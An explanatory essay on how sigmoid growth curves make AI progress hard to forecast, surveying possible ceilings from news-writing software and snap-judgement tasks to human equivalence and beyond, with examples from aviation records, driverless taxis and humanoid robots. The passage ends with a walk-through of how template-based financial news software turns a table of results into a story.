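# Where the growth curve of machine learning levels off, and whether it stops at human ability

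## Growth curves, ceilings and the meaning of human level

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for example, can be trained on thousands of messages that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its sorting matches theirs. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer below, and training changes the numbers in every layer in small steps that reduce the error.

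Neural networks are decades old, but deep neural networks took over the field only after 2012. Accuracy then rose on standard tests of image recognition, speech recognition and translation, along with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), spending by technology companies and the number of papers published each year. These quantities need not share a limit. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, while spending stops growing when investors lose patience, and the number of papers stops growing when the supply of researchers runs out. People who asked in those years where the growth would level off mostly wanted to know what the machines would be able to do. Their guesses ranged from writing routine news, and little more, to equaling a human being in everything.

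### The logistic curve

The question presupposes a sigmoid, which is any S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which obeys the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

Here x is the quantity that grows, t is time, and dx/dt is the speed of growth at a given moment. The constant r is the growth rate when nothing stands in the way. K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and never passes (mathematicians call it the asymptote). If x has the value x₀ at the start, the solution is

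x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) e^(−rt))

While x is small compared with the ceiling K, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so the equation is approximately dx/dt = r x. This is exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. As x rises, the bracket shrinks and the percentage growth rate falls, to three quarters of r when x is a quarter of K and to one tenth of r when x is nine tenths of K. The amount added per year, r x − r x²/K, is a parabola in x that is zero at 0 and K and peaks halfway between them. It therefore increases each year until x reaches K/2, the inflection point, and decreases after that.

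Take a quantity that starts at 1 and has r = 0.5 a year, so that free growth multiplies it by about 1.65 annually.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 54 | 55 |
| 15 | 95 | 1,531 | 1,808 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

At year 4 the curve with the low ceiling is 6% below the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 15 the exponential is nineteen times as high. The curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches its inflection point after 9.2 years, and the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 after 18.4, so a ceiling a hundred times higher adds only about nine years of accelerating growth. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about when growth will slow and still be far off about how high it will go.

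### What early data leave out

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021) that the main difficulty is that the forecaster does not know the curve is logistic. The usual explanation assumes a logistic curve and attributes the difficulty to noise. Such a curve has three unknowns (r, K and the starting value), so three perfect measurements would determine it, but real measurements contain errors.

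The factor (1 − x/K) is a damping term, and its linear form depends on simplifying assumptions. Suppose that everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the whole population. Once half the population has caught a disease, half of an infected person's friends have already had it, so each infected person passes it on at half the early rate. Real people have friends in common, differ in how many they have, and change their habits in an epidemic, so the true damping term is some other function that is near 1 at the start and 0 at the ceiling. The early cases may give no information about its later shape.

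Armstrong and three co-authors turned the post into a paper, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021). Its extreme case is a damping term that stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Under that rule, the ceilings of 100 and 10,000 in the example above would produce identical curves until the quantity reached 50, late in the eighth year, and even perfect measurements before then could not tell them apart. Milder cases are easy to find. The paper simulates two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group and a large one, with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts tracked each other for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New products pose the same problem. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if enthusiasts differ from everyone else, their purchases give no information about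 how many others will buy.

Early fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. They place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, which for a logistic curve means a ceiling near twice the present level, because the curve bends at half its ceiling. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters announced an imminent peak, but production kept rising. A paper of July 2020 projected a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections; when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times that. They advise reading an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth is strongly damped from the start.

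Knowledge from outside the data makes the ceiling easier to estimate. In one test, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the range of ceilings allowed at the outset, 0 to 2, was centred on the right answer. Knowing the ceiling itself helps more. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. If each case initially infects R₀ others and the population mixes evenly, herd immunity arrives once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of people have caught the disease, which is two thirds when R₀ is 3. Neither figure requires fitting a curve to case counts, though R₀ is uncertain in the first weeks of a new disease.

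Machine learning has no obvious counterpart to the population, and the nearest thing is the brain. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, made the case for using it in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He argued that there is no trend to extrapolate for tasks that machines cannot yet do at all, but that the brain proves a physical system can do them with limited resources. Erdil put those resources at roughly 10^15 operations a second, some 10^24 operations in the first thirty years of life, the experience of one lifetime, and a learning procedure compact enough to fit in the genome, at under 100 megabytes. Developers in early 2025 could match the computation and, for most tasks, the data, but they lacked the learning procedure.

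The brain's existence is outside knowledge of the kind Armstrong asked for, but unlike the population in an epidemic, it gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. The brain is made of ordinary matter and already has human ability, so basic physics does not prevent machines from reaching that level, though cost, data or ignorance still might. The brain's existence gives no reason to expect growth to stop at human level.

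### Whether to draw a bend that nobody can place

In September 2025 forecasters argued online about how to model AI progress, given that its growth must eventually slow and nobody knows when. The argument began with a complaint about charts that show progress rising exponentially to the edge of the page. Critics said that an exponential is the wrong model from the start because all growth runs out of something, and that people who look at such charts make foolish decisions about their money and careers. A modeller who believes the limit is far off should say so and explain why. Declining to guess doesn't protect anyone either, since an investor who never thought about a crash loses as much in one as an investor who predicted wrongly.

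Defenders of the exponential answered that it is a local model, like the rule in elementary physics that a spring's force is proportional to its stretch. Students learn that rule with a warning that it fails for large stretches. Drawing an S-curve means choosing a damping term, and nobody has the evidence to choose one. In practice, people draw the curve with the present at the halfway mark. If the present is really at the one per cent mark, that picture is worse than an exponential with a cut-off on the time axis. One participant had bet money that progress would fall below the exponential, but he said his reasons were particular facts about AI, not a fitted curve.

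The defenders are more convincing about how to draw the curve, because *Sigmoids behaving badly* gives evidence against using early data to predict where growth will level off. But the critics are right that a forecast over decades needs some view of the limit. Forecasters could meet both demands by giving a range of ceilings with a reason for each, though surprisingly few publish one.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes Lindy's law as a default for forecasters who have no theory: expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age a survives another s years is a/(a + s). The essay dates the era of large-scale AI training from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The result depends heavily on the starting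 date, and counting from 2012 gives about 12%. The rule also covers only how long the trend will last, not how high the ceiling is. It is useful as a corrective to the habit of assuming that a trend is flattening now. The essay lists examples of this habit: official projections of birth rates and solar power, which repeatedly showed the trend flattening when it in fact continued, and a recent attempt to fit a flattening curve to AI's own record.

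### One curve after another

A correct forecast of one technology's ceiling can mislead when the question is about a whole field. Aviation is the standard example. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first recognised speed record in November 1906, at 25.6 miles per hour. The official absolute speed record for a crewed aeroplane has stood since 28 July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft averaged 2,193.16 miles per hour over two runs (Rhodes, *Absolute Blackbirds*, 2011).

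Between those dates the record did not follow a single S-curve. Propeller aircraft with piston engines reached 469 miles per hour in April 1939 and then barely got faster. Decades later a rebuilt navy fighter called Rare Bear took the piston record to 528, a gain of 59 miles per hour, according to This Day in Aviation. The obstacle was shock waves, which form on the blades before the aircraft itself reaches the speed of sound, as *Supersonic Propellers* explains. A sigmoid fitted to the propeller records in 1939 could have got their ceiling about right, but it would have been far too low for aeroplanes in general, because the jet engine was coming. A high-level US Navy study of about 1938 had ended research on jet propulsion because it concluded that gas turbines would always be too big for anything smaller than a ship, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

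A jet held the official airspeed record by November 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts average growth at 16 miles per hour a year up to the mid-1950s and 129 from 1956 to 1965. In 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 added as much in one flight as the old trend would have added in 19 years. The record rose by about 11 miles per hour a year from 1965 to 1976 and has not risen since. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia without checking them, but its records for 1965 and 1976 match those Rhodes gives.

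Astral Codex Ten uses this history too, and attributes the last plateau to ramjets reaching their limit. The engine was in fact a turbojet that routed some air around part of its core at high speed, according to the New England Air Museum's *Pratt & Whitney J58*. More importantly, faster flight was possible, since a pilot had already taken the rocket-powered X-15 to 4,519 miles per hour in 1967. Customers had stopped paying for speed. Eldon Joersz, who flew the record, told Rhodes that the industry's emphasis afterwards moved from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. A curve can level off because of a physical limit or a lack of demand, and the two kinds of plateau look the same on a chart.

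The main method in machine learning has already changed more than once. In Erdil's account, supervised learning, which is training on examples with the right answer attached, dominated from 2012 to 2019, and economists of the time described AI as a machine for cheap prediction. Generative models that produce text and images followed, and then models that improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply. Erdil reprints a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what the systems of the day could do. The table leaves out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, the abilities that people cared about most by 2025. This history doesn't guarantee that another method will follow, but it does mean that a slowdown in one method is weak evidence of a slowdown in the field, unless there is also a reason why no other method will take over.

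### Measures with a top and measures without

Some growth curves flatten because the measurement scale has a maximum. A system cannot answer more than 100 percent of questions correctly, so the score of a system that keeps improving must follow a roughly S-shaped curve, even if its ability is not levelling off. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. That maximum is known in advance and does not indicate how far the technology can improve.

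Whether growth appears to level off can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the share of correct answers, p, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), equal their starting value times e^(rt), so they grow exponentially without a ceiling. When a system improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, but progress seems to be running out because the first step adds nine percentage points and the second less than one. For somebody who needs a thousand correct answers in a row, the second step matters far more than the first.

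The distortion is reversed at the bottom of the scale. A benchmark on which every system scores close to zero shows no progress for years, and a straight line through those scores would put success decades or centuries away. Erdil rejects such projections because benchmark scores have repeatedly departed from straight lines.

Other measures have no built-in maximum, such as speed, or the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. If one of these curves flattens, the limits of the measure are not the cause, at least as long as the testers have long enough tasks. Measures can also disagree over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence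 of acceleration. A claim that AI is or is not levelling off therefore has to name a measure before anyone can test it.

### Which people, and which tasks

"Human level" could be any of at least four lines on the chart. At a given task, a machine can match the average person, a trained expert, or the best person in the world. The fourth sense is matching a capable person at all tasks, and only a machine that does this is equivalent to a human.

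The distances between these lines vary with the task. Nearly everyone recognises cats about as well as anyone can, so the human range is narrow and a steadily improving machine will cross it quickly. In advanced mathematics, the average adult scores zero on problems that a specialist solves in an afternoon. A machine may therefore be above the average for years and still below the specialist, and two observers can disagree in good faith about whether it has reached human level. The result also depends on the test conditions, since a person with a time limit and no reference books is easier to match than the same person with a week and a library.

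Unlike the other senses of "human level", the one that covers all tasks depends on a system's weakest ability. A system could beat the best human at a thousand tasks and still not be a human equivalent because it falls short at one more. So an average across many benchmarks, even one far above the human score, doesn't show that a system is a human equivalent.

There is also some reason to expect that machines will take longest to match people at perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room, are hard for machines, while many that are hard for people, such as long arithmetic, are easy for machines. Evolution had an immense time to refine perception and movement but very little to refine abstract reasoning. Erdil concludes that machines should reach human performance first on tasks where they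 have plenty of data and people have no such inherited advantage, and he counts scientific reasoning among these tasks. If he is right, AI may surpass the best scientists years before it can do everything a capable person does.

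## The possible stopping points between a news-writing program and a human equivalent

Every exponential eventually flattens, as Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) put it, and the open question is how far AI's curve rises first. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once headed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, raised the same question in a 2017 essay on bad predictions. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) illustrated his point with storage on mobile phones, which grew exponentially until phones could hold a typical user's music and photos, then grew only slowly.

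The phone example should encourage forecasters a little. Someone could have estimated where storage would level off from how much music people own, without fitting a curve. A guess about where machine learning will level off needs a similar reason, something that runs out at a particular level of ability. There are possible reasons for at least seven levels.

| Ceiling | What stays out of reach | What would count against it |
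|---|---|---|
| Routine text | Any story whose facts do not arrive as tidy data | A program that reports an unforeseen event accurately from raw documents |
| Perception and snap judgements | Work that takes a person minutes or hours of thought | Programs that write working software or prove theorems |
| Expert skill where a program can check the answers | Sound judgement in law, politics or management | Blind reviewers who prefer the machine's judgement to an expert's in such a field |
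| Broad ability that needs a supervisor | Any job in which one rare mistake is very costly | Machines that do such a job for years with nobody on call |
| Desk work only | Nursing, plumbing, clearing up a stranger's kitchen | A robot that does unfamiliar household jobs as fast as a person |
| A human equivalent | Whatever no capable person could do | Steady improvement past the best people in open-ended research |
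| Beyond a human equivalent | Only what physics, cost or missing information rules out | A long standstill at the level of capable people, on measures with room above it |

Few people who argued for one of these levels said that machines would stay there forever. Most expected a long delay, which would end when somebody found a new method.

### Routine text and snap judgements

The lowest guess is that machine learning levels off at programs that turn a match score or a company's quarterly figures into a short news report. Newsrooms already had such software in the 2010s. It is limited by human labour, because a person has to decide what each kind of report should contain, and writing more football reports doesn't make the program any better at covering a trial. Even then, it was hard to defend this as a ceiling for the whole field, because deep learning was succeeding with photographs and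 speech, for which nobody had managed to write good rules.

The next ceiling comes from a rule of thumb by Ng (2016), who then led about 1,200 people working on AI at the Chinese company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, he told business readers that AI could probably automate, either now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. His examples were watching security video for suspicious behaviour, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

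Ng based the rule on supervised learning, the dominant method of the day, which needs a great many examples. A photo tagger takes tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Snap judgements suit the method because people can label a picture in a second. An hour of a lawyer's thought is much harder to record, and most of it never reaches paper. Ng allowed that a breakthrough could take machines beyond one-second tasks, though he saw no clear path to one.

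In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that even the one-second rule was too optimistic. He asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and opened the paper with a remark by François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the neural-network library Keras. Chollet had said in December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. This was narrower than claiming that deep learning was approaching a wall, because it did not address problems where deep learning had barely begun.

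Marcus had better evidence in experiments where models failed after a small change to the task. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. In the 1990s, Marcus himself had trained small networks to return whatever number they received, written in binary, but he showed them only even numbers. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly, but when given 15 they returned 14. Every number in training had ended in the digit 0, so they had never learned to put a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks can handle cases that fall between their training examples but fail on cases outside them. He wrote that machines could not do many things that people do in a second, such as understanding a sentence.

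Deep learning has passed the one-second ceiling. By 2025 people were using deep networks to write software and solve mathematics problems, and chatbots now answer the common-sense questions that Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. In his partial defence, Marcus never proposed abandoning deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a job that also needs hammers and wrenches, and today's systems do call on calculators, search engines and other conventional software.

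The economist Robin Hanson, a well-known sceptic, argued more about economic value than ability. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes, which makes for impressive demonstrations although most of the value of pipes is in the small ones. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning really needed simple statistics on cleaned-up data. Hanson was responding to Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within two decades. He reasoned that if a change of that size were coming, firms should already be having awe-inspiring success with the new methods in many fields, but he heard that most attempts did worse than the old methods. Driverless cars might be an exception, but even if they replaced most drivers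 in a few decades, that would be an ordinary rate of automation. For the rate to be extraordinary, ten more occupations as large would have to be automated in the same period.

Hanson relied on practitioners' accounts and was writing about one use of machine learning, prediction from a firm's own data. A reader who commented on *This AI boom will also bust* asked whether the boom would bust at all, or whether more general methods that need less data and supervision would supersede it. Something like that happened when generative models arrived, since a firm can use one without first collecting and cleaning its own data. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson discussed the pace of progress more broadly and put machines that match people's general abilities at least a century away, partly because this boom looked to him like the earlier ones.

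### Expert skill where a program can check the answers

A machine at this ceiling would beat every expert at Go and write programs that pass their tests, but give poor advice on whether to settle a lawsuit. This is because reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, and may need millions of attempts. The rules of Go provide that signal automatically at the end of each game. A lawsuit takes years and happens once, and nobody learns what the other choice would have led to.

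Marcus gave an early version of this argument. He expected deep learning to work best in highly stable worlds such as Go, whose rules never vary, and less well in politics and economics, which change constantly. As a warning, he cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches and did well at first, but then missed the peak of the 2013 season. He also asked what training set could help a student decide whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience, or help a cyclist deal with a rope caught in the spokes.

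The cyclist can try several methods and know within minutes whether each has worked, but the student can live only one of the two lives, so nobody can compare them. Answers differ in how long they take to check and how much checking costs, from seconds for a piece of software to years for a drug, and some can never be checked. If checking is the true limit, progress should arrive in roughly that order and slow gradually, with no sharp stopping point. Human experts also have to learn from late and ambiguous feedback, so a machine that learned from their written judgements might match them in such fields, even if it had no way to surpass them.

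Software is the clearest present case. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) was scathing about much of the AI industry but acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, which he called a high-impact but narrow field. He attributed the progress to companies specialising these models and limiting what they may do. On the checking argument, the progress came instead from having tests that a program either passes or fails. Legal drafting could help to decide between the two explanations, because a firm can control it strictly but can't quickly test whether a contract will hold up. Fast progress there would favour Brooks's explanation.

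### Broad ability that needs a supervisor

A system can be good at a wide range of work and still make mistakes too often, or too strangely, for anyone to let it work unsupervised. Driverless cars are the longest-running test of this limit. Most of the training data is ordinary driving, so machines learn it fairly quickly. Many rare situations remain, and another million miles of ordinary driving adds few examples of any one of them.

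In 2017, "driverless car" meant a car that would take passengers where they asked with no further human control, at least within a set area and in suitable weather. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions by industry executives from that time. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgment none had come true.

Yet people in several American cities now ride in taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was operating in five of them at the start of 2026, and had an estimated 1,800 cars in August 2025. Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025. He still won't call the service driverless, because a car in difficulty can contact a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and tells it what to do. The companies don't publish how often this happens. Brooks says it is believed to happen every few miles, but gives no source.

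Brooks saw one of these difficulties on the steep street where he lives. A Waymo with no passengers came down the hill while a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the side of the truck. The car tried three times to get past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it backed off. Then it sat still for a while, turned round in two stages and left uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had pointed it in the right direction. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

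This kind of help is harder to supply than average demand suggests, because many cars can need it at once. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour and the requests arrive evenly, 17 workers can handle them. If each car instead needs a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 workers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo paused the service. It later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively and ask for help less often.

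Whether this is a ceiling depends on how fast the requests for help are falling, which outsiders can't see. Brooks's own record is a reason to be somewhat cautious about pessimism. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He has since conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like one, eight years early, but he defends the forecast on the ground that people assist the cars. That distinction may not matter to passengers, but it matters to the company's finances because each remote worker it hires reduces the savings from removing the driver.

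The delay did less harm to the field than Marcus feared. He warned in 2018 that if driverless cars disappointed, AI as a whole could suffer a sharp fall in popularity and funding. The cars did disappoint, at least by the 2017 timetable, but language models (programs trained to continue text) were soon drawing in more money than ever.

Brooks now makes much the same complaint about those models. He argues that they learn a probability for each possible next word, so they produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. Lawyers have filed briefs with invented precedents, and the first time Brooks used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling nonexistent functions in Apple's software. He expects the important work of the next ten years to go into mechanisms that constrain the models, and he doubts that more training will necessarily make them better. His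 account fits the first stage of their training better than the later stage, in which developers reward answers that a program has checked, and one bad first experience is weak evidence about current models. His claim will be proved wrong if the error rate on long tasks keeps falling without new constraints on the models.

### Desk work without physical work

Moravec's paradox suggests that machines will lag behind people longest in the skills that evolved earliest, such as perception and movement. A machine at this stopping point could do any job that a person does through a screen and keyboard, such as keeping a plumbing firm's accounts, but the firm would still need human plumbers.

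One obstacle is a lack of data. The internet is full of text, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they work. Practice in simulation also helps robots less than it helps game-playing programs. A program that trains on StarCraft will face the same game in its matches, whereas a robot has to work in a world that its simulation models only in part. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares DeepMind's successes in StarCraft with a video of its football-playing robots, which fell over repeatedly.

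The other obstacle is hardware, and a better learning method would not remove it. According to Brooks, humanoid robots run for minutes on a battery, cannot get up after a fall and are unsafe to stand near while they walk. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot without power may topple onto whoever pressed the button. Makers have turned to lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall but are too weak to help an old person out of bed, one of the main jobs the makers had in mind.

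Brooks has long held this view. In 2017 he attacked a forecast that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from one million to 50,000 within ten to twenty years. He counted no robots then doing that work and no realistic demonstrations of it (*The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, MIT Technology Review). His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* extends the argument to the companies now spending hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, on training humanoids. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

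His group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and a company he founded delivered thousands of upper-body robots to factories. He is confident that today's companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, but less sure that learning is the wrong approach altogether. He formally predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036. This means at least ten more years of delay, with a good deal of improvement along the way, but he does not predict where dexterity will eventually level off. He expects the robots that succeed to be specialised machines, many of them on wheels, which people will still call humanoids.

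Driving complicates the paradox, because it is physical work that machines do far better than clearing a table. Brooks points out that a car has three controls, for steering, engine and brakes, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. The difficulty may lie more in hands and balance than in physical work in general. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks also estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and he complains that forecasters jump between the time scales of research and deployment. If he is right, the lack of useful humanoids today is weak evidence about the ceiling, and an impressive video is equally weak evidence that robots will fold laundry in ordinary homes next year.

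### A human equivalent, or something beyond it

In the 2010s, sceptics of superintelligence (a machine far better than people at nearly everything) objected that nobody had evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. The objection is fair, but it does not locate the limit. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* tries to. It dates from after 2022, but it makes the case for a stop near human ability more fully than most. It lists five things that will constrain growth: computing power, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world.

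The steps depend on one another. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and algorithms follow the pattern of sorting methods, which made their big gains between 1956 and 1959 and only small ones afterward. Even if both kept improving, they would only deliver the same model sooner, because a better model also needs more data. Most human knowledge is already in books and on the internet, and the post assumes for the sake of argument that developers have used a tenth of it. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data again, so using the rest would improve performance only as much as the last tenfold increase did. After that, a machine would have to produce new knowledge by experiment, which takes time however fast the machine thinks. Drug discovery, for example, has become steadily harder even with more people working on it. Simulation can't replace experiment,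 because a simulated world contains only what its makers already assume. Even a mind a thousand times cleverer than ours couldn't predict some things, because small unmeasured differences in a complex system such as the weather grow into large ones.

The author concludes that the upper limit is probably a very intelligent human who keeps all human knowledge in their head. But no such human exists, and a machine that could recall and connect everything in chemistry, medicine and law would already be well beyond a human equivalent. The author also says that the limits will take effect once AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", but a factor of ten in either direction covers most of what people disagree about. The author is right that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, which strengthens the argument against a sudden takeoff. However, there is no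 reason for any of the five constraints to take effect at the level of a capable person.

Readers of the post criticized its treatment of algorithms, which the author agreed was its weakest part. They pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models do, so a more data-efficient way of learning must exist. The author replied that evolution may have done the equivalent of the early training and left each child only the fine-tuning. Erdil's figure for the genome, under 100 megabytes, makes that reply harder to defend, since a language model's training text is thousands of times larger. A small set of instructions could still do a lot, as a short program can, but it would then amount to a better learning method, and engineers might find one too.

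One commenter accepted that the curve would be a sigmoid but expected it to level off far above human level. Neurons fire between one and a hundred times a second, and computers run much faster. The birth canal also limits the size of a human brain at birth, while data centres have no comparable limit. These facts make it unlikely that humans are at the limit of what is possible, but they don't show where that limit is or how much it would cost to approach it.

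Many people in the industry now expect growth to continue past a human equivalent. Axios reported in 2025 that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic believe the same kind of model will keep getting better as it gets bigger, until it can improve itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters who study the inputs closely are more cautious. They think developers can keep scaling up at the present rate for another few years, mostly by building more data centres, but they are unsure whether self-improvement will speed things up after that. A few more years of growth could end before or after models reach a human equivalent.

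Even without any limit near human ability, machines would not surpass people by the same margin at every task. In arithmetic, they can exceed human ability almost without limit. But a forecast of next month's weather is limited by what anyone can measure today, so the best possible machine might be only slightly better than a good meteorologist.

### Why the levels do not form a ladder

Real systems do not pass the ceilings in the order the table lists them, from low to high. DeepMind's Atari program learned to match or beat expert players at a large number of video games, a level few people reach at any of them. But when researchers moved the paddle in Breakout a little higher on the screen, or put a wall across the middle, a more advanced successor to that program failed. A child who could play the original game at all would have coped with either change. Marcus used the case to show that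 the program had no concept of a paddle or a wall.

Brooks explains why such results mislead people. In Boing Boing's summary, he separates performance, doing a task well, from competence, being able to apply the same expertise to related tasks. The two go together in people. Someone who can recognise a photograph of a frisbee game in a park also knows a good deal about weather, parks and games, and a strong chess player will usually be good at chess with altered rules. Observers assume that a machine that performs as well as a person is also as competent, and wrongly place it on a human scale.

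If we score a machine on each task as a multiple of what a capable person achieves, the person scores 1 on everything. A machine that scores 50 at Go and 0.2 at folding laundry is neither above nor below the person. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. The same machine can be past one of the seven ceilings and stuck at another, and it can need supervision on work that it usually does better than its supervisor.

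There may therefore never be a machine that is equal to a person. A machine becomes a human equivalent only when its lowest score reaches 1, the human value. If two abilities both double every year, one starting at 8 and the other at one eighth, the weaker reaches 1 after three years, by which time the stronger has reached 64. Growth could stop exactly at a human equivalent only if every ability flattened at the level of a capable person, including arithmetic, in which machines passed that level long ago. It is easier to imagine growth ending unevenly. If dexterity levelled off at 0.3, a human equivalent would never exist, however high the other scores went.

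## Software that writes the news

The guess that machine learning would level off at routine news was based on real products. In the early 2010s two American companies, Automated Insights and Narrative Science, sold programs that wrote publishable reports of ball games and company results. The programs used natural language generation, which turns structured data into prose, as Wright (2015) explained in *Algorithmic Authors*. Structured data is information in a predictable layout, such as a box score or a spreadsheet. Robbie Allen, who founded Automated Insights, recalled in *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves* (2017) that people he approached in 2011 doubted software could write such reports.

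### From a table of figures to a story

Suppose that Harlow, an invented maker of pumps, publishes its quarterly results, and a data supplier enters them in a table.

| | This quarter | A year earlier | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $84.0 million | $80.0 million | not supplied |
| Net profit | $6.3 million | $7.2 million | not supplied |
| Profit per share | 42 cents | 48 cents | 38 cents |

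The program starts with arithmetic. Revenue is up 5%, profit is down 12.5%, and profit per share is 10.5% above the forecast. It then compares these results with thresholds that editors chose in advance. If the editors decided that a gap of more than 10% between forecast and result is large, Harlow's gap qualifies, and the program selects the storyline for a company that beat expectations. Another rule might require a mention of any large fall in profit. A third might reserve the verb "jumped" for revenue growth above 15%, which leaves "rose" for Harlow. Last, the program fills the blanks in stored sentences:

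> **Harlow tops forecasts despite lower profit**
>
> On Tuesday, Harlow reported a quarterly profit of $6.3 million, down from $7.2 million a year earlier. The pump maker earned 42 cents a share, beating the average analyst forecast of 38 cents. Revenue rose 5% to $84 million.

If the forecast had been 39 cents, the gap would have been under 8%, and the story about Harlow would not have used that headline or the word "easily". If profit fell because a flood closed the factory, the story will not mention the flood, because the table does not record floods. The program also does not learn from writing the story. A person wrote every rule, so strictly speaking this software was not machine learning.

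Automated Insights' program, Wordsmith, worked in much this way for the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor, listed the questions a reporter would ask of the figures, such as whether the company made a profit and whether it did better than a year before. She and her colleagues settled on a handful of storylines, and programmers turned them into code. A human reporter has a rough sense of when results are surprising, but the AP had to give Wordsmith exact ranges. At Narrative Science, too, staff configured the software by hand for each new type of data, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Is the Future of Journalism Computerized?*

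Some of this preparation required news judgement. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, used Narrative Science's software to write profiles of 52,000 American schools, each with a comparison to another school. The editors allowed comparisons only within a district or state, because economic conditions and policies differ too much between states. Most of the early drafts contained errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers changed the code so the same mistakes would not recur in thousands of other profiles.

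### More stories, much the same skill

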